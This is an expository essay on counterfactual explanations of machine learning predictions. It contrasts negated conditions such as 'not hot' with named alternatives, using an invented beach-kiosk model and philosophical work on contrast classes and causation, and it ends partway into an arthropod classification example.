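# Counterfactual explanations of model predictions that name an alternative instead of a negation

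## What a counterfactual explanation says, and what "not hot" leaves open

A counterfactual explanation states how a machine learning model's prediction would have differed had something else been the case. In the standard example, a model denies a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. They meant the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one next time. None of these uses requires the applicant to know how the model works inside.

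In ordinary speech, people often phrase a counterfactual as a negation, as in "had it not been hot, the beach would have been empty". They can also name a replacement for the heat, either another temperature ("had it been mild" or "had it been cold") or a different sort of property ("had it been sunny rather than hot"). "Not hot" covers several kinds of weather, and a model may make different predictions for them. A counterfactual's condition is the property of the input that it changes. A negated counterfactual specifies only that the condition doesn't hold, while a named alternative is the specific property that replaces it.

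### The nearest input with a different prediction

A classifier is a function that assigns each possible input to one class. Each input is a list of features, such as income or temperature, and each feature has its own set of possible values. If those sets are finite, we can picture the classifier as a table with a row for each possible input and its class, as Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) do in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. For most real models, nobody could write out the table. Inputs that share a class form regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction changes. With two numerical features, the boundary is a line or curve on a graph.

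A counterfactual explanation identifies an input on the other side of that boundary. Wachter and colleagues defined it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had other values and everything else stayed the same. Many inputs usually fit this description. The ideal one, in their view, changes the values as little as possible, and they called it the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of conditionals. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) still describes a counterfactual explanation as the minimal changes to an input that would lead to a different predicted class.

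To find such an input, Wachter and colleagues turned the training of a model around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to the correct labels. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights *w* fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* the candidate counterfactual and *y′* the target score. The squared term is a loss that measures how far the model's output for *x′* is from *y′*. The function *d* measures the distance between *x* and *x′*, and λ sets the weight of the loss against that distance. In practice one solves for *x′*, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Because this search can get stuck in a local optimum, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept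 the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, write the objective more simply as *L(h(c), y) + d(x, c)*, with one term to obtain the wanted prediction from the model *h* and another to keep the counterfactual *c* near the original.

The loss determines whether a candidate qualifies at all. Which of the qualifying candidates becomes the explanation depends on *d*, and the choice of *d* makes a large difference. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an exactly average prediction. Take a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an LSAT score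 of 48, for whom the network predicted an above-average result:

| Distance function | Grade-point average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared Euclidean, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Manhattan, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Which input counts as "closest" depends on the distance measure someone chooses. The impossible grade-point average of −1.6 appears because grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, even a wildly unrealistic change in them adds little to the distance. The Manhattan distance used here divides each feature's absolute change by a measure of how much that feature usually varies, then adds up the results. It tends to leave most features unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommended it as a sensible first choice,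 to be refined for the task.

Earlier work had less need of such a measure. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the method back to Martens and Provost, who explained why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by listing words whose absence would have changed the label. A word is either on the page or not, so the negation fully describes the change. But an income that is not £30,000 must be some other amount, which the negation leaves unspecified. The paper by Wachter and colleagues contains both forms. They begin with a formula adapted from the theory of knowledge, "If q were false, S would not believe p", in which *q* explains why *S* believes *p*. A few lines later, their own definition replaces the negation with variables that "instead had values" other than the actual ones, though they do not remark on the change.

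Shmueli and colleagues also distinguish two directions for working with a counterfactual, which they define as an IF-THEN statement whose IF part is untrue or unrealised. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, researchers choose the IF part in advance (a patient takes the drug) and estimate the THEN part. In explainable AI, researchers start with the THEN part they want and search for an IF part that produces it, as Wachter and colleagues do. Someone who asks a model "what if it had been mild?" is working in the direction of causal inference, because they have already chosen the alternative.

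### Contrasts in the condition and in the outcome

So far the contrast has been between two inputs, but it can also be between two outcomes. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, points out that writers use "counterfactual" for both. When people judge what caused an event, they imagine a case in which the supposed cause was absent. When they ask why the event happened, they often have in mind another event they had expected instead. Miller keeps "counterfactual" for the imagined change in the cause. For the outcomes, he uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact" and "foil". The fact is the outcome that occurred, and the foil is the outcome the question contrasts it with.

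We can ask what a model would have predicted had the input been different, which is a contrast on the condition side, or why it predicted this rather than that, which is a contrast on the outcome side. An answer to the second question is a contrastive explanation. The choice of foil affects which features belong in the answer. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of an algorithm that correctly labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings are all relevant to why it chose "crow". They don't explain why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", because a magpie has them too, so a good answer to that question would mention the magpie's white colouring.

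A contrast class is the set of alternatives against which one compares a condition or an outcome. The term is Bas van Fraassen's. He held that a why-question has the underlying form "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where *X* is the contrast class and the asker takes for granted that *P* is true and the other members are false. Alan Garfinkel made a similar case with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed rather than earning an honest living, which is presumably what the journalist wanted to know. For Garfinkel, an explanation always concerns a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives to it".

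A bare negation doesn't specify which alternative, or foil, is meant. Miller's survey illustrates this with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil might be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. "Elizabeth did not open the door" covers all of these and many more. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Lipton objected that an answer to "why P rather than not-P?" would have to give all the causes of *P*, which is seldom of much use to the person asking. That is a reason not to use "rather than not" as the default when nobody has named a foil.

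"Hot" and "sunny" can describe either a model's input or its output. If they are conditions in the input, the question is what the model would have predicted on a sunny day instead of a hot one. If they are possible outputs, as in a model that captions photographs with a word for the weather, the question is why it produced "hot" rather than "sunny".

### A hot, sunny day at the kiosk

A small invented model makes the problem on the condition side easy to see. It predicts whether a beach kiosk will be busy, and it has two features. Temperature scores 0 points if it is cold, 1 if mild and 3 if hot. The sky scores 0 if it is rainy, 1 if cloudy and 3 if sunny. A total of 4 or more means busy, and anything less means quiet. There are only nine possible inputs, so here one can write out the entire table:

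| | Rainy (0) | Cloudy (1) | Sunny (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold (0)** | 0, quiet | 1, quiet | 3, quiet |
| **Mild (1)** | 1, quiet | 2, quiet | 4, busy |
| **Hot (3)** | 3, quiet | 4, busy | 6, busy |

The kiosk is busy on days that are mild and sunny, hot and cloudy, or hot and sunny. A staircase-shaped decision boundary separates these three cells from the other six.

Suppose the day is hot and sunny, so the total is 6 and the model predicts a busy kiosk. If the day were sunny but mild, the total would be 4 and the model would still predict busy. If it were sunny but cold, the total would be 3 and the model would predict quiet. So there is no single answer to what the model would have predicted had it not been hot, because "not hot" could mean mild or cold. Naming either alternative gives a single answer. The mild case is a semifactual, a changed input for which the prediction stays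 the same.

The trouble arises only on some days. If it is hot and cloudy, the kiosk is busy with a total of 4, and both replacements make it quiet (2 points if mild, 1 if cold). "Not hot" is then a good explanation, and it is shorter than a list of the replacements. The outcome in this model never causes the same trouble, because there are only two classes and the foil "not busy" can only mean "quiet".

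Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two forms of counterfactual, the negated "if it were not the case that E" and the positive "if it were the case that E". Their running example is similar to the kiosk. A classifier chooses an outing for a friend based on the temperature, which is hot, mild or freezing, and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. Had it not been freezing, it would still have chosen the cinema on a mild day, but the beach on a hot one. Their example has three classes, which adds a complication the kiosk lacks. On a hot day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier chooses the beach, and any other temperature would change that. But it would choose the mountain on a mild day and the cinema on a freezing one, so even when "not hot" guarantees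 a different prediction, it doesn't specify which one.

If "not hot" means the nearest situation in which it is not hot, the truth of a counterfactual depends on how we measure distance. On the closest-world reading that Ignatiev and colleagues describe, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in all the closest worlds where its IF part is true, and they measure closeness by the number of features that differ. Mild-and-sunny and cold-and-sunny are then equally close to hot-and-sunny, since each differs from it in one feature. The kiosk is busy when it is mild and sunny but quiet when it is cold and sunny, so it is false that the kiosk would have been quiet had it not been hot, and also false that it would have been busy. If we instead count steps along the temperature scale, mild is nearer than cold, and for the same model it becomes true that the kiosk would still have been busy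 without the heat.

An explainer built on the method of Wachter and colleagues would not consider the mild day at all, because it looks for the nearest input with the other prediction, and a mild, sunny day is busy. What it would return depends again on the distance:

- If one counts changed features, two quiet days tie for closest: cold and sunny, and hot and rainy.
- If one counts steps along each scale and squares them, the closest quiet day is mild and cloudy, because two changes of one step (1 + 1 = 2) come to less than one change of two steps (4).

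Under the first measure, an explainer might report "had it been cold, the kiosk would have been quiet". This is true, but a listener who concludes that the crowd depended on the heat will wrongly expect the kiosk to be quiet on every mild, sunny day. Under the second measure, the explanation changes the sky as well as the temperature, although the question was only about the heat.

The replacement for "hot" may come from the person asking, who perhaps had a mild afternoon in mind without saying so. It may also come from the programmer who chose a distance function, quite possibly for reasons unrelated to the weather. For the hot, sunny day, the replacement determines whether the counterfactual prediction is "busy" or "quiet", and nothing in the kiosk model specifies which replacement to use.

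## Kinds of alternative, from strict negation to a different sort of property

The possible replacements for "hot" differ in how much they specify about the imagined day. "Not hot" only rules out heat, while "cold" also gives another temperature. "Sunny" describes the sky and doesn't by itself rule out heat.

### Contradictories and contraries

Since Aristotle, logicians have distinguished contradictories from contraries. Two statements are contradictories if one must be true and the other false, like "it is hot" and "it is not hot". They are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false, like "it is hot" and "it is cold", which are both false on a mild day. Laurence Horn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), explains the difference through two of Aristotle's principles. The law of non-contradiction, that opposed statements are never true together,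 applies to both kinds. The law of excluded middle, that at least one of the pair must be true, applies only to contradictories.

"Cold" entails "not hot", but not the reverse. In the kiosk's table of nine possible days, six are not hot, and only three of those are cold. A claim about what would happen if it were not hot therefore covers more cases than a claim about what would happen if it were cold, and can be wrong in more of them.

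A statement has only one contradictory, apart from differences of wording, but it can have many contraries. Horn and Heinrich Wansing point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) that contradictory negation is therefore an operator, meaning a rule that turns each statement into exactly one other, and that there is no such rule for contraries. Explanation software can form "not hot" from "hot" without any information about the weather. To produce a contrary, it needs a list of the values that temperature can take and some reason to choose one of them.

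Aristotle divided contraries further, into those that have something between them (black and white) and those that don't (odd and even, for whole numbers). "Hot" and "cold" are of the first kind if the model has a value for mild days. If a programmer records every day as either hot or cold, then every day that is not hot is cold, and the negated counterfactual and the named alternative describe the same input. So whether "cold" differs from "not hot" depends partly on how the programmer encoded the feature.

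Horn and Wansing describe a widespread tendency in everyday speech to strengthen a contradictory into a contrary. For example, people who say "I don't want to go" usually mean that they want not to go. Someone who hears "had it not been hot" may similarly picture a cold day, though this would need to be tested experimentally. Vague words cause a different problem, because many people will accept that a borderline case is neither tall nor not tall. A classifier avoids this problem because its input gives each day exactly one temperature, even where a person would hesitate to call the day hot or not hot.

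### Other values of the same feature

"Cold" and "mild" are both contraries of "hot". "Cold" is the polar contrary, at the opposite end of the scale, and "mild" is an intermediate. This distinction applies only when a feature's values are ordered, and for many features they are not. In Amgoud and Cooper's example of the classifier that plans an outing, one feature is the friend's favourite activity. Reading has no opposite among the activities, and none lies halfway between reading and climbing. Climbing is still a contrary of reading, because the feature takes one value at a time.

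Pan (2026), in *Modus Tollens and Counterfactuals and Counterfactual Reasoning*, treats the contradictory, the polar contrary and the intermediate as three types of negation. Each divides up some broader concept, such as the day in the sense of 24 hours:

- The contradictory negation of "daytime" is "non-daytime". Together they cover the whole day.
- The opposite negation is "night", which differs most from "daytime". Together they leave part of the day uncovered.
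- The intermediary negation is "dusk", which lies between the opposites and fills the gap.

For integers, the three negations of "positive" are "non-positive", "negative" and "zero". For "hot", they are "not hot", "cold" and "mild". Pan writes that opposites are "not mutually exclusive", which is confusing, because no integer is both positive and negative. Judging by the examples, Pan seems to mean that opposites aren't exhaustive.

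Pan's division comes with a logic in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If *v* is the degree of truth, then *v*(cold) = 1 − *v*(hot), and a separate formula with an adjustable parameter λ gives the value for "mild". The contradictory takes the larger of the two:

$$v(\text{not hot}) = \max\{v(\text{cold}),\, v(\text{mild})\}$$

The logic computes "or" by the same rule, so "not hot" amounts to "cold or mild", as it does for the kiosk. The degrees are harder to accept because, by Pan's calculation, the contradictory of a completely true statement is still partly true. With λ at 0.7, a completely hot day would be "not hot" to degree 0.3, although a contradictory should be false whenever the original statement is true. A classifier whose inputs are plainly hot, mild or cold can use the three-way division without the degrees.

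Pan calls all three "logical negation", so "cold" and "mild" also count as negations of "hot". There is some precedent for this in Horn and Wansing, who begin from a broad notion of negation as a relation between an expression and another whose meaning is in some way opposed to it. But Pan also describes logical negation as an operation that yields a statement with the opposite truth value. "Cold" fits that description only because of the graded truth values. If statements can only be true or false, "hot" and "cold" are both false on a mild day.

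If "cold" and "mild" count as negations of "hot", the claim that every counterfactual starts from a negation becomes hard to refute, because "had it been cold" can be accepted as another instance. This broad usage also puts explanations with different answers under one label, as with "cold" and "mild" on the kiosk's hot, sunny day. It is clearer to say that only "not hot" negates "hot" and to call "cold" and "mild" named alternatives.

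Pan's logic also doesn't cover the counterfactuals that explain predictions. Pan starts from a rule, "if A then B", and reasons backwards from the failure of B. If a car moving at constant speed accelerates whenever someone adds fuel, then a car that didn't accelerate got no fuel. With opposites instead of negations, the conclusion would be that a car that slowed down got less fuel, which is doubtful even as an inference because the driver may have braked. Pan sets aside sentences that run forwards from a changed condition, such as "If it hadn't rained yesterday, then I wouldn't have taken the umbrella". The explanation "Had it not been hot, the kiosk would have been quiet" has the same form.

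The classification is still useful, but it applies only to alternatives within a single feature. Daytime, dusk and night are all parts of a day, and hot, mild and cold are all temperatures. "Sunny" is not a temperature, so the classification doesn't cover an explanation that replaces a temperature with "sunny".

### A property that can hold at the same time

The difficulty with "sunny" is that it is compatible with "hot". A day can be both, either or neither:

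| Condition and alternative | Kind of alternative | Can both hold? | Can both fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, not hot | Contradictory | No | No |
| hot, cold | Polar contrary | No | Yes, on a mild day |
| hot, mild | Intermediate | No | Yes, on a cold day |
| reading, climbing | Another value of an unordered feature | No | Yes, if the friend prefers something else |
| hot, sunny | Property of another feature | Yes | Yes, on a mild, rainy day |

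Properties of different features are usually compatible, but not always. A weather model might record snow and temperature in separate columns, but snow would still exclude heat in any realistic data. "Had it been snowing" would then imply that it wasn't hot, although it wouldn't specify how cold it was. In the kiosk model, all nine combinations of temperature and sky are possible inputs, so "sunny" has no effect on the temperature.

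Lipton argues in *Making a Difference*, a sequel to his 1990 work on contrastive explanation, that the two sides of a contrast like "sunny rather than hot" need not exclude each other, although "rather than" usually suggests a choice. His subject is outcomes, so he is discussing a fact and its foil. In his main example, Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. It makes sense to ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted it, even though both men could have done so and Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. The asker also doesn't have to believe that one outcome excludes the other. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize won't withdraw the question on learning that the committee sometimes awards two.

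If Lipton is right, one can't always explain "this rather than that" by explaining *this* and adding that it prevented *that*. Lipton looks instead for a cause in Smith's history that has no counterpart in Jones's. He still has to explain why "rather than" sounds exclusive, and he suggests that Jones stands in for a Smith who never had paresis, with whom the asker would really like to compare the actual Smith. Those two Smiths exclude each other, but the second never existed, so the asker points to Jones.

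Naming an alternative also makes the question more precise, because it holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Lipton gives the example of a famine in India during a drought, when the government had no food reserves. The drought explains why India had a famine that year and not in other years, when it also lacked reserves, while the lack of reserves explains why India had a famine and other countries with the same drought did not.

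"Sunny rather than hot" has no such stand-in. Naming Jones brings in a whole medical history, whereas the word "sunny" describes only the sky. A speaker could fix this by pointing to an actual day. If last Sunday was sunny and mild, "had it been like Sunday" specifies the temperature as well as the sunshine.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, rejects Lipton's description of the paresis case. On his analysis, the case contains two questions, why Smith got paresis rather than escaping it and why Jones escaped it rather than getting it. Within each question, the alternatives exclude each other. He calls the comparison of the two men a "contrast of parallels" and denies that it forms a contrast class, because in his view the members of a contrast class can't be compatible. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than wear a red sweater?" is senseless unless something stopped Adam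 from doing both. On hearing "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than the pear?", a listener would normally assume that Adam wouldn't have eaten both fruits. If he had planned to eat both, a good answer first corrects that assumption and then explains why he ate only the apple, rather than only the pear or both.

For a model's input, Gijsbers's restatement is the more practical of the two approaches. A counterfactual about a prediction changes the features of a single day, so there is no second patient to compare it with. Combinations of features also exclude each other even when the single properties don't, since no day is both hot-and-cloudy and hot-and-sunny. But the restatement still leaves a choice between mild and cold, because "only sunny" means sunny and not hot.

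The same distinction applies when "hot" and "sunny" are a model's outputs. If the model must choose a single word for a photograph, choosing "hot" rules out "sunny", but if it can attach several words, it can use both.

### How context fixes the contrast class

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) says that context determines the alternatives. On his account, a why-question has a topic (the statement that needs explaining), a contrast class (the alternatives), and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the asker wants, such as a motive or a preceding event. Depending on the context, "Why is this conductor warped?" may ask why this conductor is warped rather than another one, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. For "Why does this material burn yellow?", he suggests a contrast class of the possible flame colours, which are all values of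 one feature.

Van Fraassen's condition on the contrast class is weaker than Gijsbers's. The alternatives to the topic have to be false, but they don't have to be incompatible with it. In his own version of the paresis case, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has the disease if they both have it. For the contrast, it is enough that Paul is healthy, even if only by luck.

The question "why was it hot rather than sunny?" and the counterfactual "had it been sunny rather than hot" both make sense on a hot, cloudy day, because "hot" is true and "sunny" is false. On a hot, sunny day, the question doesn't arise, because it was sunny as well. The counterfactual is also odd, because the sun is already out and only the heat would change.

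### Three readings of "sunny rather than hot"

Suppose, then, that the day is hot and cloudy, with a total of 4 and a busy kiosk. What would the model have predicted had it been sunny rather than hot? The sky changes from cloudy to sunny, but the sentence doesn't settle the temperature:

| Reading | Imagined day | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the sun and keep the heat | Hot and sunny | 3 + 3 = 6 | Busy |
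| Swap the heat for sun, with mild air | Mild and sunny | 1 + 3 = 4 | Busy |
| Swap the heat for sun, with cold air | Cold and sunny | 0 + 3 = 3 | Quiet |

A simple program would keep the heat, though this may look like a misreading. If a programmer follows Wachter and colleagues in keeping everything else the same, and treats "sunny" as the whole change, the program will set the sky to sunny and leave the temperature at hot, so the words "rather than hot" will have no effect on the result.

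A listener who follows those words will remove the heat and must then choose another temperature, because the model can't score a day without one. Mild air keeps the kiosk busy and cold air makes it quiet, so the two readings that fit the wording fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Context may show which one is meant. An owner wondering whether to open in April probably has mild sunshine in mind, while one thinking about January has cold sunshine in mind.

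Using a distance measure to find the nearest alternative won't reliably give the intended reading. The nearest sunny day to a hot, cloudy one is hot and sunny, whether distance counts changed features or steps along each scale, because only the sky has to change. If a programmer also requires that the new day not be hot, mild and cold sunny days tie at two changed features each. Adding up squared steps makes the mild day closer, at 1 + 1 = 2 against 1 + 4 = 5 for the cold one, though the person who asked may have meant the cold day.

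The effect of an alternative also depends on the starting day. A hot, rainy day scores 3, so the model predicts a quiet kiosk. "Had it been sunny rather than hot" leads to the same three imagined days as before, with the same totals. The hot, sunny day and the mild, sunny day would now change the prediction, and the cold, sunny day is the semifactual. Starting from the hot, cloudy day, the cold, sunny day changed the prediction and the other two were semifactuals.

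A speaker who names a compatible alternative therefore also has to say whether the condition it displaces stays and, if not, which value replaces it. Otherwise, the explanation has as many readings as the displaced feature has values. The kiosk example has three temperatures and so three readings, but a model that recorded whole degrees from 0 to 40 would allow 41. A contrary doesn't need this detail, because a new temperature automatically removes the old one. With "sunny", the speaker has to give the temperature too, as in "had it been sunny and mild instead of cloudy and hot, the kiosk would still have been busy".

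## Whether a counterfactual has to start from a negation

"Had it been sunny and mild" contains no "not", but one could still hold that negation comes first. To find out whether a prediction depends on the heat, we imagine the heat gone, and on this view "sunny and mild" only adds detail to a day we have already imagined as not hot. Philosophers' work on counterfactuals and causation supports an argument against this view:

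1. A counterfactual is true if its THEN part holds in the closest possible worlds where its IF part holds. The IF part can be any statement, with or without a negation.
2. If the IF part states only that something did not occur, the ranking of worlds by closeness settles what occurred instead.
3. Different replacements can have different results.

If the argument is sound, "had it not been hot" is one counterfactual among many, and its truth can depend on an unstated alternative to "hot".

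### Truth in the closest worlds

The closest-world account comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, start from Stalnaker's version of 1968: consider a world where the IF part is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual world, and see whether the THEN part is true there. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, assumed that we can rank all worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one. He allowed ties, but no other world is as close to the actual world as it is to itself. He wrote "if *A* were true, *C* would be true" as

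$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C$$

and counted it as true if some world where *A* and *C* both hold is closer than every world where *A* holds and *C* doesn't. (It is also trivially true if *A* is impossible.)

This rule doesn't require *A* to be a negation. A stock example, "If this match were struck, it would light", contains none. Lewis didn't even require *A* to be false. If *A* is true, the closest world where it holds is the actual one, so the counterfactual is true if *C* is true.

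The negation comes from Lewis's theory of causation. He defined causal dependence between events that occurred using David Hume's idea that if the cause had not existed, the effect would not have existed either. For events that did not occur, he said that one depends on another if it would have occurred had the other occurred. Both definitions are special cases of a more general idea in the same paper, that one family of alternatives can depend on another. In these cases each family has only two members, "it occurs" and "it doesn't occur", which is the smallest possible number. A barometer's reading and the air pressure form larger families. The reading depends on the pressure if, for each pressure the air might have had, the barometer would have shown the matching reading, and each of these counterfactuals names a pressure.

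### What occurs instead

Lewis deliberately left the measure of similarity open. He thought that people balance many respects of similarity, that the result is vague, and that a correct analysis of causation has to be vague in the same way. When a counterfactual names an alternative, such as "had it been cold", the similarity ranking determines what else would have been true of the day, but with "had it not been hot" it has to determine the temperature as well.

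A counterfactual that starts from a negation may describe only a slight change. Suppose a model records the temperature in degrees, "hot" means 30 or more, and today it is 33. A day of 29 degrees is not hot, but a day of 29.9 is closer to today, and one of 29.99 is closer still. There is no closest day that is not hot, a possibility Lewis allowed for, but most people would call all the close ones hot. "Had it not been hot, the kiosk would have been quiet" would then be a claim about a drop of just over 3 degrees.

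Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, came to see this as a defect in his own analysis. He wrote that the closest way for an event *C* not to occur is for a very similar event, one that is almost *C*, to replace it. The replacement would probably have almost the same effects as *C*, so the counterfactual may not have the truth value we expected. Lewis thought that when asked to suppose that *C* did not occur, people imagine *C* cleanly removed from history, with nothing similar in its place. So even for him, "had *C* not occurred" had at least two readings, and his ranking did not produce the one he attributed to ordinary thinkers.

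The choice of alternative can also reverse a causal verdict. Suppose Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), Hitchcock argued that moderate smoking is causally relevant to lung cancer only relative to a specified alternative. It causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with heavy smoking. The phrase "had she not smoked moderately" covers both alternatives.

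According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), the main reply is that an ordinary counterfactual theory does settle the case. We ask whether Jane would have developed cancer without the cause, and the theory may imply that her smoking caused it. But this reply omits the word "moderate". "Had she not smoked" means that she abstained, while "had she not smoked moderately" leaves open what she did instead.

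Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, had earlier put numbers on the problem, using an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In a drug trial, patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. Many probabilistic theories of causation test whether the moderate dose helps by comparing the chance of recovery with it and without it. "Without it" means on a placebo or on a strong dose. If a patient is equally likely to get either,

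$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{not moderate}) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$$

Since 0.55 is more than 0.4, the moderate dose counts as preventing recovery. But a doctor would be foolish to withhold it on that basis from a patient who couldn't afford the strong dose. The conclusion also reverses if placebos outnumber strong doses by more than five to two, even though the drug and the patients are the same.

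Hitchcock concluded that the full causal story is a function from doses to chances of recovery. Ordinary causal claims convey parts of this function. It is useful to know that a moderate dose does better than a placebo and worse than a strong dose. Comparing it with "not moderate" shows only that the moderate dose isn't the best one. The negation is handled here by averaging over the other doses, which requires their proportions, and in Lewis's theory by closeness, which requires a ranking, but the words "not moderate" don't contain this information.

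### From an absence to a range of alterations

Lewis could have repaired his analysis by stipulating that "had *C* not occurred" always means a clean removal. He preferred to look at many altered versions of *C*. By an alteration he meant either a slightly different version of the event or a similar event in its place, and he declined to say where one ends and the other begins. On his definition of 2000, *C* influences *E* if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations *C*₁, *C*₂, … and a range *E*₁, *E*₂, …, at least some of which differ, such that

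$$C_1 \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} E_1, \quad C_2 \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} E_2, \quad \ldots$$

The alterations may include removing *C* completely, but they don't have to. Lewis added that *C* causes *E* if a chain of influence leads from *C* to *E*.

Lewis's example of a major and a sergeant shows the advantage of naming an alternative. Both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the superior officer when orders conflict, so they advance because of the major. Removing either order doesn't reveal this, because the soldiers would still have obeyed the other officer and advanced. The difference between the officers appears only when we replace their orders. If the major had shouted "Take cover!" or "Retreat!", the soldiers would have done so, but they would still have advanced if the sergeant had shouted either.

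Someone testing by negation would conclude that neither order mattered. They could make the same mistake about a model. If they removed a feature and the prediction stayed the same, they might conclude that the feature has no effect, even though another value of it would have changed the prediction.

Lewis's analysis still depends on similarity, because it considers a range of alterations that are "not too distant", and that phrase is vague. In the kiosk example, only cold weather would change the prediction on the hot, sunny day. Heat therefore influences the prediction if cold is near enough to count, but not if the range stops at mild. Lewis accepted that influence comes in degrees, depending on how many alterations there are, how varied they are, and how much the effects differ. His definition does at least require considering the alternatives one by one, which a single counterfactual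 about the absence of *C* doesn't.

### Contrasts on both sides

Jonathan Schaffer went further in 2005 by making the alternatives part of the causal relation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he holds that causation relates four things: *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**. Suppose Pablo chooses blue paint for a canvas when he could have chosen red or green. His choice of blue rather than red causes the canvas to be blue rather than red. It doesn't cause the canvas to be blue rather than green, because if he had chosen red, the canvas wouldn't have been green.

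Both causes and effects need alternatives, because effects go on to be causes. When one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, the fall of the second is first an effect and then a cause. If only causes had alternatives, that fall would have an alternative as a cause but not as an effect, so the effect in the first step wouldn't match the cause in the second.

Schaffer's form also covers causation by omission, by reading an apparent absence as an actual event contrasted with a possible one. "The gardener's failure to water the flowers caused them to wilt" becomes the claim that what the gardener did (watch television, say), rather than watering them, caused the flowers to wilt rather than bloom.

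Critics object that ordinary causal claims, such as "the short circuit caused the fire", name only two things, and that people make them even when no contrast has come up in the conversation. Defenders answer that "Ann prefers chocolate" also names only two things, although a preference is always for one thing over another. Neither point settles what causation is. For explanations of predictions, the practical question is whether leaving out the alternative can mislead, and a condition from the philosopher Robert Northcott helps to answer it.

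Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, lets both the cause and the effect have a class of alternatives. He concludes that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause have the appropriate relation to the alternatives to the effect. The kiosk's hot, cloudy day is a uniform case, so "not hot" is an adequate contrast. On the hot, sunny day, the class of all days that are not hot fails Northcott's condition, and one has to narrow the class to get an answer.

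### Explaining the difference between a fact and a foil

The foil affects which causes belong in an explanation, as with the crow and the magpie. Lipton proposed a rule for selecting them, called the difference condition. To explain why *P* rather than *Q*, one must cite a cause of *P* that has no corresponding event in the history of not-*Q*. In the paresis case, Smith's syphilis satisfies this condition because Jones never had syphilis.

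Lipton developed the difference condition partly in response to Lewis, who had explained why he visited Monash University in Australia rather than Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. Lewis's rule was to cite a cause of the actual visit that wouldn't have been a cause of the other visit. Lipton replied that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass this test, since it wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash, and it would fail the difference condition because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

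Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* gives a formal version for structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and equations that determine some variables from others. An explanation of why *P* rather than *Q* is a pair of settings for the same variables. The actual setting must be part of a cause of the fact *P*, and the other must be part of a cause of the foil *Q* in some hypothetical version of the situation. No variable can have the same value in both settings, which is Miller's form of the difference condition. The settings must also cover as many variables as possible, so that the explanation includes the whole difference between the two cases.

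His classification example is a simple model that identifies arthropods by their features:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spider** | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| **Beetle** | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| **Bee** | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| **Fly** | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

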